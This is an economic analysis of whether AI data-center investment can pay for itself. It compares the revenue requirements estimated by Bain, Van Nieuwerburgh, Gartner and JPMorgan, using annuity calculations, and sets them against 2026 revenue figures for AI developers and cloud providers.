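The last column assumes that all AI sales follow the same pattern as the example. If cloud providers alone must take in $6 trillion, and they receive 60% of what customers spend, customers must spend $10 trillion. If the $6 trillion is instead the sum of every company's reported revenue, customers need to spend only $3.75 trillion, because the $2.25 trillion of it that reaches cloud providers is counted twice.

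Bain's comparison makes sense only if the $6 trillion comes from final customers, because the $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of expected revenue it subtracts consists of subscriptions, advertising and what businesses pay for AI, all of which come from outside the industry. But the 25% comes from cloud providers, which get part of their revenue from other technology companies. Applying it strictly to cloud revenue would mean customers had to pay more than $6 trillion. In the example, spending equal to 25% of customers' payments is 42% of the cloud provider's own revenue, close to Alphabet's ratio in the third quarter of 2026.

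In practice the difference should be smaller than in the table. When Google sells a Gemini subscription and runs the model in its own data center, it receives the whole $100, and no other company's revenue is involved. The more AI that hyperscalers sell directly, the less it matters whose revenue Bain meant. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent a lot of computing, so adding their revenue to the cloud providers' would overstate progress toward $6 trillion.

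Investors' money can distort the count further. An AI company that receives $100 from customers might pay the cloud provider $130 and cover the difference by selling shares. The cloud provider's accounts would then look healthier than customer demand justifies. This is a good reason to count what customers pay, even when judging whether a cloud provider can afford its next data center.

### Running the calculation backwards

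Bain calculates the revenue needed to support planned spending, but the same ratio can be used to calculate how much spending the expected revenue would support. If spending is 25% of revenue, expected revenue of $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion would support $300 billion to $450 billion of AI infrastructure spending in 2031, much less than the industry is already spending in 2026. Even at 50%, it would support only $600 billion to $900 billion.

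Spending of $1.5 trillion in a year can't be 25% of revenue if revenue is no more than $1.8 trillion. Bain hopes that new products will raise revenue. Companies could also build less, or their older businesses, lenders and shareholders could keep covering a larger share of the cost, as they do now. The arithmetic doesn't show which of these is most likely.

If companies are to spend $1.5 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2031 without large contributions from other businesses or new investors, customers will have to pay several trillion dollars a year for AI. Even if spending were 50% of revenue, which is higher than the hyperscalers' combined ratio in 2026, the required revenue would be $3 trillion. The $6 trillion figure is much less certain, because it depends on a ratio that the largest cloud companies have already exceeded.

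## Other calculations of the revenue AI must earn

Other forecasters include a hurdle rate, which Bain's method leaves out. They calculate how much revenue a set of data centers must earn to give its owners a return of, say, 10% a year on what it cost. JPMorgan's answer is about $650 billion a year and a Columbia University professor's is $3.55 trillion, while Gartner gives a total of $8.5 trillion through 2030. The estimates differ mostly because the forecasters make different assumptions about running costs and how long the equipment lasts, and less because they disagree about how much companies will build.

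### From a return to a revenue figure

The method treats a data center like a loan. A lender who charges 10% interest on $100, repaid in equal yearly payments over six years, receives $22.96 a year. An average of $16.67 of each payment repays the $100, and the rest is interest. An investor who buys $100 of computers that will be worthless after six years needs the same $22.96 a year, after running costs, to earn 10%.

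The number that turns a cost into a yearly payment is the *annuity factor*. For a yearly return *r* over *n* years, it is:

annuity factor = (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) ÷ *r*

At a 10% rate of return, the annuity factor over six years is 4.355, so a $100 asset must bring in $22.96 a year ($100 divided by 4.355). The factor rises to 8.514 over 20 years and to 10 for an asset that lasts forever, so a long-lived asset has to bring in much less cash each year.

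Two divisions then give the required revenue:

yearly cash needed = cost ÷ annuity factor

required revenue = yearly cash needed ÷ operating cash-flow margin

At a margin of 50%, an owner needs $2 of revenue for every $1 of cash.

### A 200-megawatt campus

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, applies this kind of test to the AI data centers under construction in the United States. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes a typical campus for training AI models, which draws 200 megawatts and costs about $8.2 billion. The building costs $2.2 billion, the power supply $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. After cooling and other overheads, the campus can power about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with 72 chips in each rack.

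Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that computing equipment lasts six years. To earn 10% on $5.6 billion of it, the owner needs $5.6 billion ÷ 4.355, or $1.29 billion a year. The split between return and recovered cost changes as the owner gets the money back:

| Year | Money still invested at the start | Return at 10% | Cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.60 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.73 billion |
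| 2 | $4.87 billion | $0.49 billion | $0.80 billion |
| 3 | $4.08 billion | $0.41 billion | $0.88 billion |
| 4 | $3.20 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.97 billion |
| 5 | $2.23 billion | $0.22 billion | $1.06 billion |
| 6 | $1.17 billion | $0.12 billion | $1.17 billion |

If the building and power supply last 20 years, which is Lee and Greenbaum's figure for the building, they need another $2.6 billion ÷ 8.514, or $0.31 billion, a year. The campus therefore has to produce $1.59 billion of cash a year, which takes $3.18 billion of revenue at a 50% margin.

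The site has about 84,000 chips, so this is roughly $38,000 per chip per year, or $4.31 an hour if customers rent every chip around the clock. If the chips are idle 30% of the time, the price must be $6.16 an hour.

A 50% margin leaves the other $1.59 billion for running costs, which is a lot for a site like this. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the campus would cost about $120 million a year. The right margin depends on what kind of company the calculation describes. A company that only rents out computers might well keep more than half its revenue, while one that also develops models, employs researchers and serves millions of free users might keep much less.

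The formula also assumes that the equipment earns the same amount every year, although customers pay less for older chips. If the cash from each chip fell by 20% a year, the equipment would have to bring in $1.97 billion in its first year and $0.65 billion in its sixth. This is a serious difference for a single campus, which would need most of the money early, but it matters little for an industry with chips of every age, because the average would be $1.21 billion a year, slightly below the original $1.29 billion.

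The campus fails Bain's test because replacing its equipment every six years and the rest of the campus every 20 costs an average of $1.06 billion a year at constant prices, or 33% of revenue. The campus would need revenue of $4.25 billion to bring this down to Bain's 25%. At the same margin, its investors would then earn nearly 19% a year, so Bain's ratio is a stricter test than a 10% return for a company that isn't growing.

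### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how sensitive the $3.18 billion is to each of them:

| Change to the example | Yearly revenue needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.18 billion | |
| Investors only want their money back | $2.13 billion | −33% |
| Hurdle rate of 12% | $3.42 billion | +7% |
| Hurdle rate of 15% | $3.79 billion | +19% |
| Building and power supply last 30 years | $3.12 billion | −2% |
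| Computing equipment lasts eight years | $2.71 billion | −15% |
| Computing equipment lasts three years | $5.11 billion | +61% |
| Margin of 33% | $4.82 billion | +52% |

Raising the hurdle rate from 10% to 12% adds only 7% to the required revenue, although news reports give the rate the most attention. Even if investors wanted no return, the required revenue would still be two-thirds of the original figure, because the equipment wears out so quickly that most of the cash goes to recovering its cost. The life of the building also has little effect. The result depends mainly on the margin and the life of the chips.

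### Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh's updated model covers 188 gigawatts of new US data center capacity in operation by 2032, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity*. Building that capacity would cost nearly $9 trillion between 2025 and 2032. The finished data centers would need $3.55 trillion in annual revenue to earn a return of 10% a year.

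This requirement applies to data centers in mature operation, when the buildings, power systems and computers all work normally. It isn't a forecast of sales in 2032, and some sites that open that year will take longer to fill. The 10% is an *unlevered* return, calculated as if the owner paid the whole cost without borrowing. An owner who borrowed half the money at 6% would earn roughly 14% on the other half if everything went to plan, but would lose money faster if it didn't.

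The 188 gigawatts equal 940 campuses of 200 megawatts. Multiplying the $3.18 billion by 940 gives $2.99 trillion, $560 billion less than the result of Van Nieuwerburgh's model. Rising construction costs explain most of the difference. The $8.2 billion is a 2025 price, and it rises by about 4% a year, according to 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*. At 2025 prices, 188 gigawatts would cost $7.7 trillion, but the model's investment is about 17% higher, at $9 trillion. Applying the same formula to that amount gives $3.49 trillion a year, within 2% of the model's result.

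Changing the assumptions affects the model's result much as it does for the single campus. If computing equipment lasts only three years, the required revenue rises 61%, to $5.7 trillion. If the margin is about one-third, it rises to $5.38 trillion. With both changes, it rises to about $8.6 trillion. Three years is pessimistic, since customers still rent much older Nvidia chips. A margin of one-third is plausible, since Alphabet's was about 33% in the third quarter of 2026.

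Van Nieuwerburgh has already revised the estimate once. In September, he estimated that 183 gigawatts of capacity would require $3.725 trillion in revenue a year. The update includes more capacity but a lower revenue requirement, so the requirement per gigawatt fell by about 7%, from $20.4 billion to $18.9 billion. Total investment fell by 13%, from $10.3 trillion to nearly $9 trillion. This drop doesn't measure a change in construction costs, because the $10.3 trillion included early spending on another 118 gigawatts that would open after 2032.

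The weakest part of the model is probably its estimate of construction. Bain expects nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide by 2030, while Van Nieuwerburgh projects 188 in the United States alone by 2032. The updated model starts from announced projects and allows for cancellations and downsizing. But Jefferies found that most US projects due in 2028 had not started, which suggests that the allowances may be too small.

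An error in the estimate of how much capacity companies will build matters less than it seems to. If they build only 100 gigawatts, the required revenue falls in proportion, to about $1.9 trillion. The required revenue per gigawatt is therefore the more useful number, because it doesn't depend much on how many projects go ahead.

Data centers can charge high rents in 2026 because computing is scarce, but Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these rents do not show what customers will pay after the sites now under construction open. The $3.55 trillion is what the data centers must bring in, which is not necessarily the total that customers must pay. If AI companies pass on only $60 of every $100 they receive from customers, as in the earlier example of an AI company and its cloud provider, customers would have to pay $5.9 trillion. That is close to Bain's figure, but only by coincidence, since it covers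 one country and uses a different test.

### Gartner's $8.5 trillion

Two weeks after Bain's chapter appeared, Gartner (2026) announced that owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030. This is a total for the whole period, so it can't be compared directly with Bain's $6 trillion a year. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) credits the research to Will Sommer, Mark McDonald and John Lovelock, and *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030* (Hart, 2026) gives the title of their report as "Prepare for AI Market Consolidation". The report advises companies that build products on other firms' AI to expect fewer suppliers, which is why Gartner cares whether those suppliers can recover their costs.

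Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, reproduces most of Gartner's announcement. Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. They would need $8.5 trillion of revenue to cover this spending, its financing and a 12% return on invested capital, Gartner's hurdle rate. Gartner forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion of revenue that it can attribute to AI data centers, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. The same analysis supports its forecast of large accounting write-downs.

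Gartner's revenue requirement may leave out running costs. The announcement lists capital spending, financing and the return, but not electricity, staff or repairs. If the list is complete, Gartner's figure is the cash owners need after paying those costs, and the revenue requirement should be higher. If running costs took half of revenue, the requirement would double to $17 trillion.

On the other hand, the owners have to recover all their costs by the end of 2030. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects yearly spending to approach $2 trillion by 2030. A data center that opens in the autumn of that year has a few months to earn back its whole cost. Ordinary investors would allow longer, because its chips will work until about 2036 and its building until 2050.

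The annuity method can estimate how much cash owners would need through 2030 without it. Hong gives total spending from 2025 to 2030 as $7.5 trillion, which leaves about $0.5 trillion for 2025. This estimate assumes that spending reaches $1.0 trillion in 2026 and rises by $0.2 trillion a year to $1.8 trillion in 2030, and that each year's purchases start earning money the year after. With a 12% hurdle rate and the same asset lives as Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, the owners would need about $3.0 trillion by the end of 2030.

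At a 50% margin, that requires $6.1 trillion of revenue. Gartner's forecast of $3.6 trillion would still fall short, but by about $2.5 trillion instead of $4.9 trillion. At a 33% margin, the requirement would be $9.2 trillion, more than Gartner's $8.5 trillion. The two peculiarities of Gartner's method largely offset each other, and the annuity method also gives $8.5 trillion at a margin of about 36%. Gartner's total is therefore reasonable, but only if the industry spends almost two-thirds of its revenue on running costs.

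Gartner expects owners to reach a 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest if spending continues on its forecast path. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, groups Gartner with Bain and concludes that much of the investment "is never going to make a return", which is a stronger claim than either firm makes. Bain's calculation doesn't include a return, and Gartner's shortfall covers a period that ends while most of the equipment is still fairly new.

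Gartner also forecasts that spending on renting AI computers will grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. If growth is steady, the four years would total about $460 billion, less than 8% of what Gartner expects companies to spend on infrastructure over the same period. Most of the return would have to come from data-center owners selling their own AI products, and neoclouds have few of those.

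### Gartner's $4.4 trillion of AI revenue

Hong also mentions a much more optimistic-looking Gartner forecast, in which revenue from AI software, services and consumer products reaches $4.4 trillion "by 2030" and owners book no more than 30% of it against their investments. The announcement that Gibson reproduces doesn't include the $4.4 trillion, and Hong's wording could mean either revenue in 2030 alone or the total up to then.

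The $4.4 trillion is almost certainly revenue in 2030 alone. Thirty percent of it is $1.3 trillion, which would contradict the $3.6 trillion that Gartner attributes to data centers through 2030 if both were totals for the same period. As a yearly figure, $1.3 trillion fits well, because revenue that grew by 50% a year to reach that level in 2030 would add up to $3.6 trillion from 2025 to 2030.

That makes Gartner's forecast for 2030 more than twice the top of Bain's range of $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion for 2031. The most likely reason is that Gartner counts far more kinds of spending as AI. IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026) reports that Gartner raised its forecast of worldwide AI spending in 2026 to $2.7 trillion and sees a $1.2 trillion opportunity in AI services by 2030. For example, a company that pays consultants to reorganize its customer service around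 AI is mostly buying people's time, and little of the money reaches a data center.

The part of Gartner's revenue figure that supports infrastructure is a fairer comparison for Bain's range of $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion in 2031. That part is $1.3 trillion in 2030, which falls inside the range. Gartner is still more optimistic, because its amount comes a year earlier and data-center owners can count all of it toward their investments, while AI companies without data centers will keep some of the revenue in Bain's range.

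Gartner's $4.4 trillion is not comparable to the $6 trillion in revenue that Bain says AI needs, because Gartner's figure includes consultants' fees, which do not pay for data centers. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that AI had nearly closed the gap.

### JPMorgan's $650 billion

JPMorgan published the lowest estimate on 10 November 2025, in a research report on financing the AI investment cycle. It calculated that a 10% return on the AI investments it modeled through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year. The bank compared this to $35 a month from every iPhone user, or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber. In January, Aliaga (2026) repeated the estimate for the bank's fund-management customers in *How is AI being monetized?*, but described it as the return on "current AI investments", which sounds as if it covers only what companies had already built.

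JPMorgan assumed a buildout of 122 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030 at a total cost of about $5.1 trillion. That is $42 billion per gigawatt, slightly more than Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion. With the same return and nearly the same cost per gigawatt, JPMorgan calculated required revenue of $5.3 billion per gigawatt, compared with Van Nieuwerburgh's $18.9 billion.

The explanation is that JPMorgan described revenue that would have to continue "into perpetuity". For an asset that lasts forever, the annuity factor at 10% is 10, so $5.1 trillion of investment needs $510 billion of cash a year. If $650 billion of revenue produces that cash, the margin is about 78%. JPMorgan didn't publish a margin with the estimate, so the 78% is only an inference, and the bank may have reached its figure another way.

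Both assumptions are generous to AI companies. The table shows what happens to the $5.1 trillion when they give way to Van Nieuwerburgh's:

| Assumptions for $5.1 trillion of investment | Yearly revenue for a 10% return |
|---|---|
| Assets last forever, 78% margin | $0.65 trillion |
| Assets last forever, 50% margin | $1.0 trillion |
| Computers last six years and buildings 20, 50% margin | $2.0 trillion |

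A perpetuity is reasonable for land or a toll bridge, but it makes little sense for computer chips unless another part of the calculation covers the cost of replacing them. Even if running a data center cost nothing, $650 billion a year would take almost eight years to return $5.1 trillion, and by then most of the equipment would have needed replacing.

Fortune (2026) reports that JPMorgan has since raised its spending forecast to $5.5 trillion. The same method would put the required revenue at about $700 billion a year. The $650 billion figure is best read as a minimum, because it assumes that AI's computers never wear out.

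### The four estimates together

| | Region | Period | Test | Margin | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain | World | 2031 | Capital expenditure is 25% of revenue | None | $6 trillion a year |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | United States | Mature operation of capacity built by 2032 | 10% return, before borrowing | 50% | $3.55 trillion a year |
| Gartner | World | Through 2030 | Spending, financing costs and a 12% return | None given | $8.5 trillion in total |
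| JPMorgan | World | Every year, forever | 10% return on investment through 2030 | None given, about 78% implied | $0.65 trillion a year |

Bain's yearly requirement is about nine times JPMorgan's. Applying the same assumptions to everyone's investment shows how much of the gap comes from the methods. With a 10% return, a 50% margin, computers that last six years and buildings that last 20, each dollar of investment requires about 39 cents of revenue a year.

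Bain's chapter covers yearly spending, so the total spent on its data centers has to come from another source. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline is a fair substitute because it has $1.6 trillion of spending in 2031, close to Bain's figure. The baseline includes about $6.0 trillion of spending from 2026 through 2030, which would pay for most of the data centers earning money in 2031.

| Investment | Amount | Yearly revenue under the same assumptions |
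|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, world, through 2030 | $5.1 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| Lee and Greenbaum, world, 2026 to 2030 | $6.0 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Gartner, world, 2025 to 2030 | $7.5 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, United States, 2025 to 2032 | $9 trillion | $3.5 trillion |

The highest figure is now less than twice the lowest, and part of the remaining difference comes from the longer period in Van Nieuwerburgh's model. On these assumptions, data center owners would have to receive between $2 trillion and $3 trillion of revenue a year for the construction that forecasters expect by about 2030 to be a decent investment.

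### What Bain's $6 trillion would yield

At a 50% margin, $6 trillion of revenue would give the industry $3 trillion of cash in 2031. After spending $1.5 trillion on infrastructure, it would have $1.5 trillion left. If data centers that cost $6.0 trillion earned $3 trillion a year throughout their lives, their owners would get a return of about 46% a year, far above the minimum any investor would require.

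The result changes quickly with the margin:

| Margin | Cash from $6 trillion of revenue | Left after $1.5 trillion of spending | Approximate yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 46% |
| 33% | $2.0 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 27% |
| 25% | $1.5 trillion | Nothing | 17% |
| 20% | $1.2 trillion | −$0.3 trillion | 11% |

These returns are somewhat too high because the $6.0 trillion leaves out equipment from 2025 that would still be running, and data centers that opened in 2027 will have earned much less in their early years. The pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. The revenue Bain says is required would give investors a 10% return only if the margin were a little under 20%. At Van Nieuwerburgh's margin of 50%, Bain's figure is more than twice the revenue they would need for that return.

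In the last row, the industry earns an acceptable return and still runs out of cash, because it is expanding so quickly.

There is a good argument that Bain's $6 trillion of revenue is too high a test of whether AI data centers are worth building, but the revenue Bain expects would still be too low for a 10% return. Earning that return on a $6.0 trillion investment takes $2.3 trillion of revenue at a 50% margin and $3.5 trillion at 33%. Bain expects today's kinds of AI product to earn $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion in 2031, which would be $0.5 trillion to $1.1 trillion short at a 50% margin and $1.7 trillion to $2.3 trillion short at 33%. If data-center owners received only 60% of what customers pay, the shortfall at a 50% margin would grow to between $1.3 trillion and $1.6 trillion. These gaps are much smaller than Bain's $4.2 trillion, and a moderate error in the revenue forecast could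 close them.

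## What AI earns now and how fast it is growing

In the third quarter of 2026, customers were paying roughly $170 billion to $270 billion a year for AI. Revenue would have to grow by about 46% to 60% a year to reach $1.8 trillion in 2031, the top of Bain's range for today's kinds of product. To reach $6 trillion, it would have to roughly double every year for five years. AI revenue has recently grown faster than that, but growth at the two largest AI developers slowed sharply in the second half of 2026.

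No one publishes an exact total for AI revenue. Most of the large companies combine AI with other sales in their accounts, so any total depends on estimates and on what it includes.

### Which sales count

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell chatbot subscriptions and charge businesses to use their models. Cloud providers rent out the computers that run AI. Advertising companies earn more when AI chooses better ads or keeps people on their sites longer. Nvidia sells chips, and consultants charge other companies to install AI.

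Only some of this money helps justify data centers. Nvidia's chip sales are part of the spending that AI revenue has to cover, and consultants keep most of their fees. Adding AI developers' revenue to their payments to cloud providers would count some of the money twice.

The total is much larger under a wider definition that includes technology services and hardware. Oxford Economics' *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* (2026) puts worldwide AI spending on that basis at $340 billion in 2025. The firm expects growth above 30% a year through 2028, which would bring spending to more than $440 billion in 2026.

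Advertising is the hardest part to measure. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the third quarter from a year earlier, and each click cost advertisers 4% more. AI may have contributed to both increases. But clicks had grown 11% over the first nine months of the year, so their growth was slowing even as growth in searches sped up. AI could account for anything from none to all of the extra $6.8 billion that Google earned from search that quarter.

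### Revenue, run-rates and contracts

*Recognized revenue* is what a company has earned under accounting rules for services it has already provided. *Run-rate revenue* is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A *backlog* is the value of signed contracts for services the company has not yet provided.

Suppose an AI company earns $1.0 billion in July, $1.2 billion in August and $1.5 billion in September. Its recognized revenue for the quarter is $3.7 billion. Multiplying the quarter's revenue by four gives a run-rate of $14.8 billion, while multiplying September's by 12 gives $18 billion. If a customer then signs a three-year contract worth $6 billion, the backlog immediately rises by $6 billion, but revenue doesn't change until the service begins.

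Run-rates are useful for fast-growing companies, whose revenue over the last 12 months understates their current size. They are also easy to inflate, because no accounting rule defines them. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Customers can cut their usage at any time, so the projection is less certain than the subscription income.

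Companies can also record the same sale differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider that keeps $20, the developer might record $100 or $80 in revenue. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's run-rates in August and warned that the companies might not calculate them the same way.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, because it had to disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public in November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the most recent quarters from the amended prospectus, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, adds enough to calculate the rest:

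| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but its growth slowed in the third quarter, when it added $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion in the second. Percentage growth becomes harder to sustain as a company gets larger, but Anthropic's growth slowed in dollars too.

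Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. This fits the accounts, since third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. The estimate also suggests growth had slowed further, to about 23% in three months.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. But *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan. In October, OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

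Quarterly revenue can rise even when run-rates are flat. If OpenAI's annual run-rate stays at $50 billion and Anthropic's at $80 billion, together they will earn $32.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 20% more than in the third. But most of that increase comes from growth before the quarter began, and if the run-rates remain flat, revenue will stop growing in early 2027.

OpenAI's problems are also weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole, because customers can easily switch and the business OpenAI loses may go to its competitors. 虎嗅网 mentions a measure of developers' spending that puts OpenAI's share at 5.9%, down from 23.9% around the release of GPT-6 in September. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, was partly to blame for the slowdown, and Forlini notes that Google's latest model is gaining customers.

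### The cloud companies

Three hyperscalers rent out most of the world's cloud computing. Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Microsoft disclosed the quarterly revenue of its equivalent, Azure, for the first time (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Increase |
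|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | 39% | $13.0 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | $10.8 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $15.6 billion |
| Total | $109.9 billion | 56% | $39.3 billion |

These totals include websites, databases and much other ordinary computing. Google Cloud also includes office software. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results give a larger figure, $63.9 billion, for "Microsoft Cloud", but that includes Microsoft 365 subscriptions, so Azure is a closer guide to what customers pay for computing.

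Part of the growth comes from AI developers. Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German article written with help from AI, reports that OpenAI alone paid Microsoft $10 billion. The article is a weak source for such an important number, but the amount is plausible. If the figure is right, OpenAI paid one supplier about as much as it received from all its customers.

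### A total without double counting

The fairest comparison with Bain's figures is what customers outside the industry pay. Adding up the third quarter and multiplying by four gives a yearly rate:

| Yearly rate, third quarter of 2026 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $108 billion | $108 billion |
| Cloud computing for other AI customers | $35 billion | $78 billion |
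| Other companies' AI products | $27 billion | $54 billion |
| Additional Google search advertising | $0 | $27 billion |
| Total | $170 billion | $267 billion |

The cloud estimate starts with the $39.3 billion increase in the three companies' quarterly revenue and subtracts the roughly $20 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI spent on computing. The high estimate attributes the whole increase to AI. That overstates AI's share, but it partly makes up for leaving out the AI revenue the companies already had a year earlier. The low estimate assumes that cloud revenue would have grown by 15% without AI.

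The subtraction is rough because Anthropic and OpenAI also rent computing from other suppliers, and because some customers buy Anthropic's models through AWS, Google or Microsoft, so the same sale may still be counted twice. Oracle and the neoclouds rent out much of their AI computing to developers and other hyperscalers, so leaving them out of a count of final customers makes less difference than their size suggests.

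The line for other companies' products is the least certain. It covers Microsoft's and Google's AI subscriptions, smaller developers, Chinese companies and businesses that build products on someone else's model. Its range assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI receive between two-thirds and four-fifths of what customers spend on models and applications.

Using the latest run-rates for Anthropic and OpenAI would add $22 billion to both ends of the range. Even the high estimate would then be below $300 billion, less than 40% of the hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure.

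### The growth needed by 2031

Bain's target year, 2031, is about five years after the third quarter of 2026. The table shows the constant yearly growth needed to reach various revenue levels in 2031, starting from each end of the range, rounded to $170 billion and $270 billion.

| Revenue in 2031 | Growth needed from $270 billion | Growth needed from $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion, the bottom of Bain's expected range | 35% a year | 48% a year |
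| $1.8 trillion, the top of Bain's expected range | 46% a year | 60% a year |
| $2.3 trillion, enough for a 10% return at a 50% margin | 53% a year | 68% a year |
| $6 trillion, Bain's required revenue | 86% a year | 104% a year |

Bain's expected revenue of $1.8 trillion doesn't look especially ambitious beside recent growth. The three cloud businesses grew by 56% in a year, even though they include a lot of non-AI computing, and Anthropic and OpenAI together grew by about 48% in a single quarter. An optimist can reasonably argue that Bain assumes an early and severe slowdown.

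But companies rarely keep growing at one rate for five years, so future revenue depends more on how quickly growth slows than on how fast it is now. Suppose AI revenue starts at $220 billion, the middle of the range, and grows by 150% in the first year. If the growth rate halves every year after that, revenue reaches $1.7 trillion in 2031. If the growth rate falls by only a quarter each year, revenue reaches $5.2 trillion. The two paths are identical in the first year, so no one could tell them apart from a few quarters of data.

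Anthropic's results don't settle the question either. Its quarterly growth rate fell by two-thirds between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the rate had been 48% at the end of 2025 and then tripled. Extrapolating from that slow quarter would have badly underestimated the next one. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the company's run-rate at $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion that December and $47 billion in May 2026.

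### The evidence from scarce computing

The companies building data centers argue that their sales are limited mainly by how much computing they can supply. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as the company could install it. He expects AWS revenue to grow by 40% in each of the next two years.

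Anthropic's spending as a buyer of computing supports this. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, about half of its computing bill. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this computing costs significantly more than what Anthropic buys under multi-year contracts. The expense helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. A company would be unlikely to pay that much extra unless it had customers waiting or badly needed the computers to develop its next models.

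Anthropic's existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. That would be surprising if most of them were only experimenting.

The price of computing has held up better than the price of AI. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that the largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Amazon's Bedrock, a service that sells access to many developers' models. Bedrock's volume of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, rose about seventeenfold. If other customers' spending grew at a similar rate, the average price of a token fell by roughly 60%.

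Cheaper tokens have not reduced total spending so far, because customers have used so many more of them. This is good evidence of demand. But usage has to grow much faster than revenue, and a slowdown in usage would quickly affect sales if prices kept falling.

### When the new data centers open

All of this evidence comes from a time of shortage. Van Nieuwerburgh, quoted in EconoTimes, warns that a shortage can't show what computing will cost once the sites now under construction open. The companies reporting strong demand are selling a limited supply, and they are all trying to increase it at once. If the supply of AI computing for rent triples and customers rent all of it at half the current price, revenue rises by only 50%.

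In Anthropic's contracts, multi-year prices are lower than short-term prices partly because buyers usually get a discount for a long commitment. But a large gap could also suggest that buyers and sellers both expect computing to become cheaper soon.

Cloud companies can answer that they have already sold much of the new capacity. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion, about three years of revenue at its current rate, according to 鲍. Microsoft has $677 billion in commercial contracts, 73% more than a year earlier, although the total includes office software as well as computing. These contracts can protect a data-center owner from falling prices for years if the customers can pay.

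### Who has promised to pay

A few AI developers account for a large part of these promises. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and about $300 billion from Oracle. If OpenAI had used none of the Microsoft computing yet, that agreement would make up more than a third of Microsoft's backlog.

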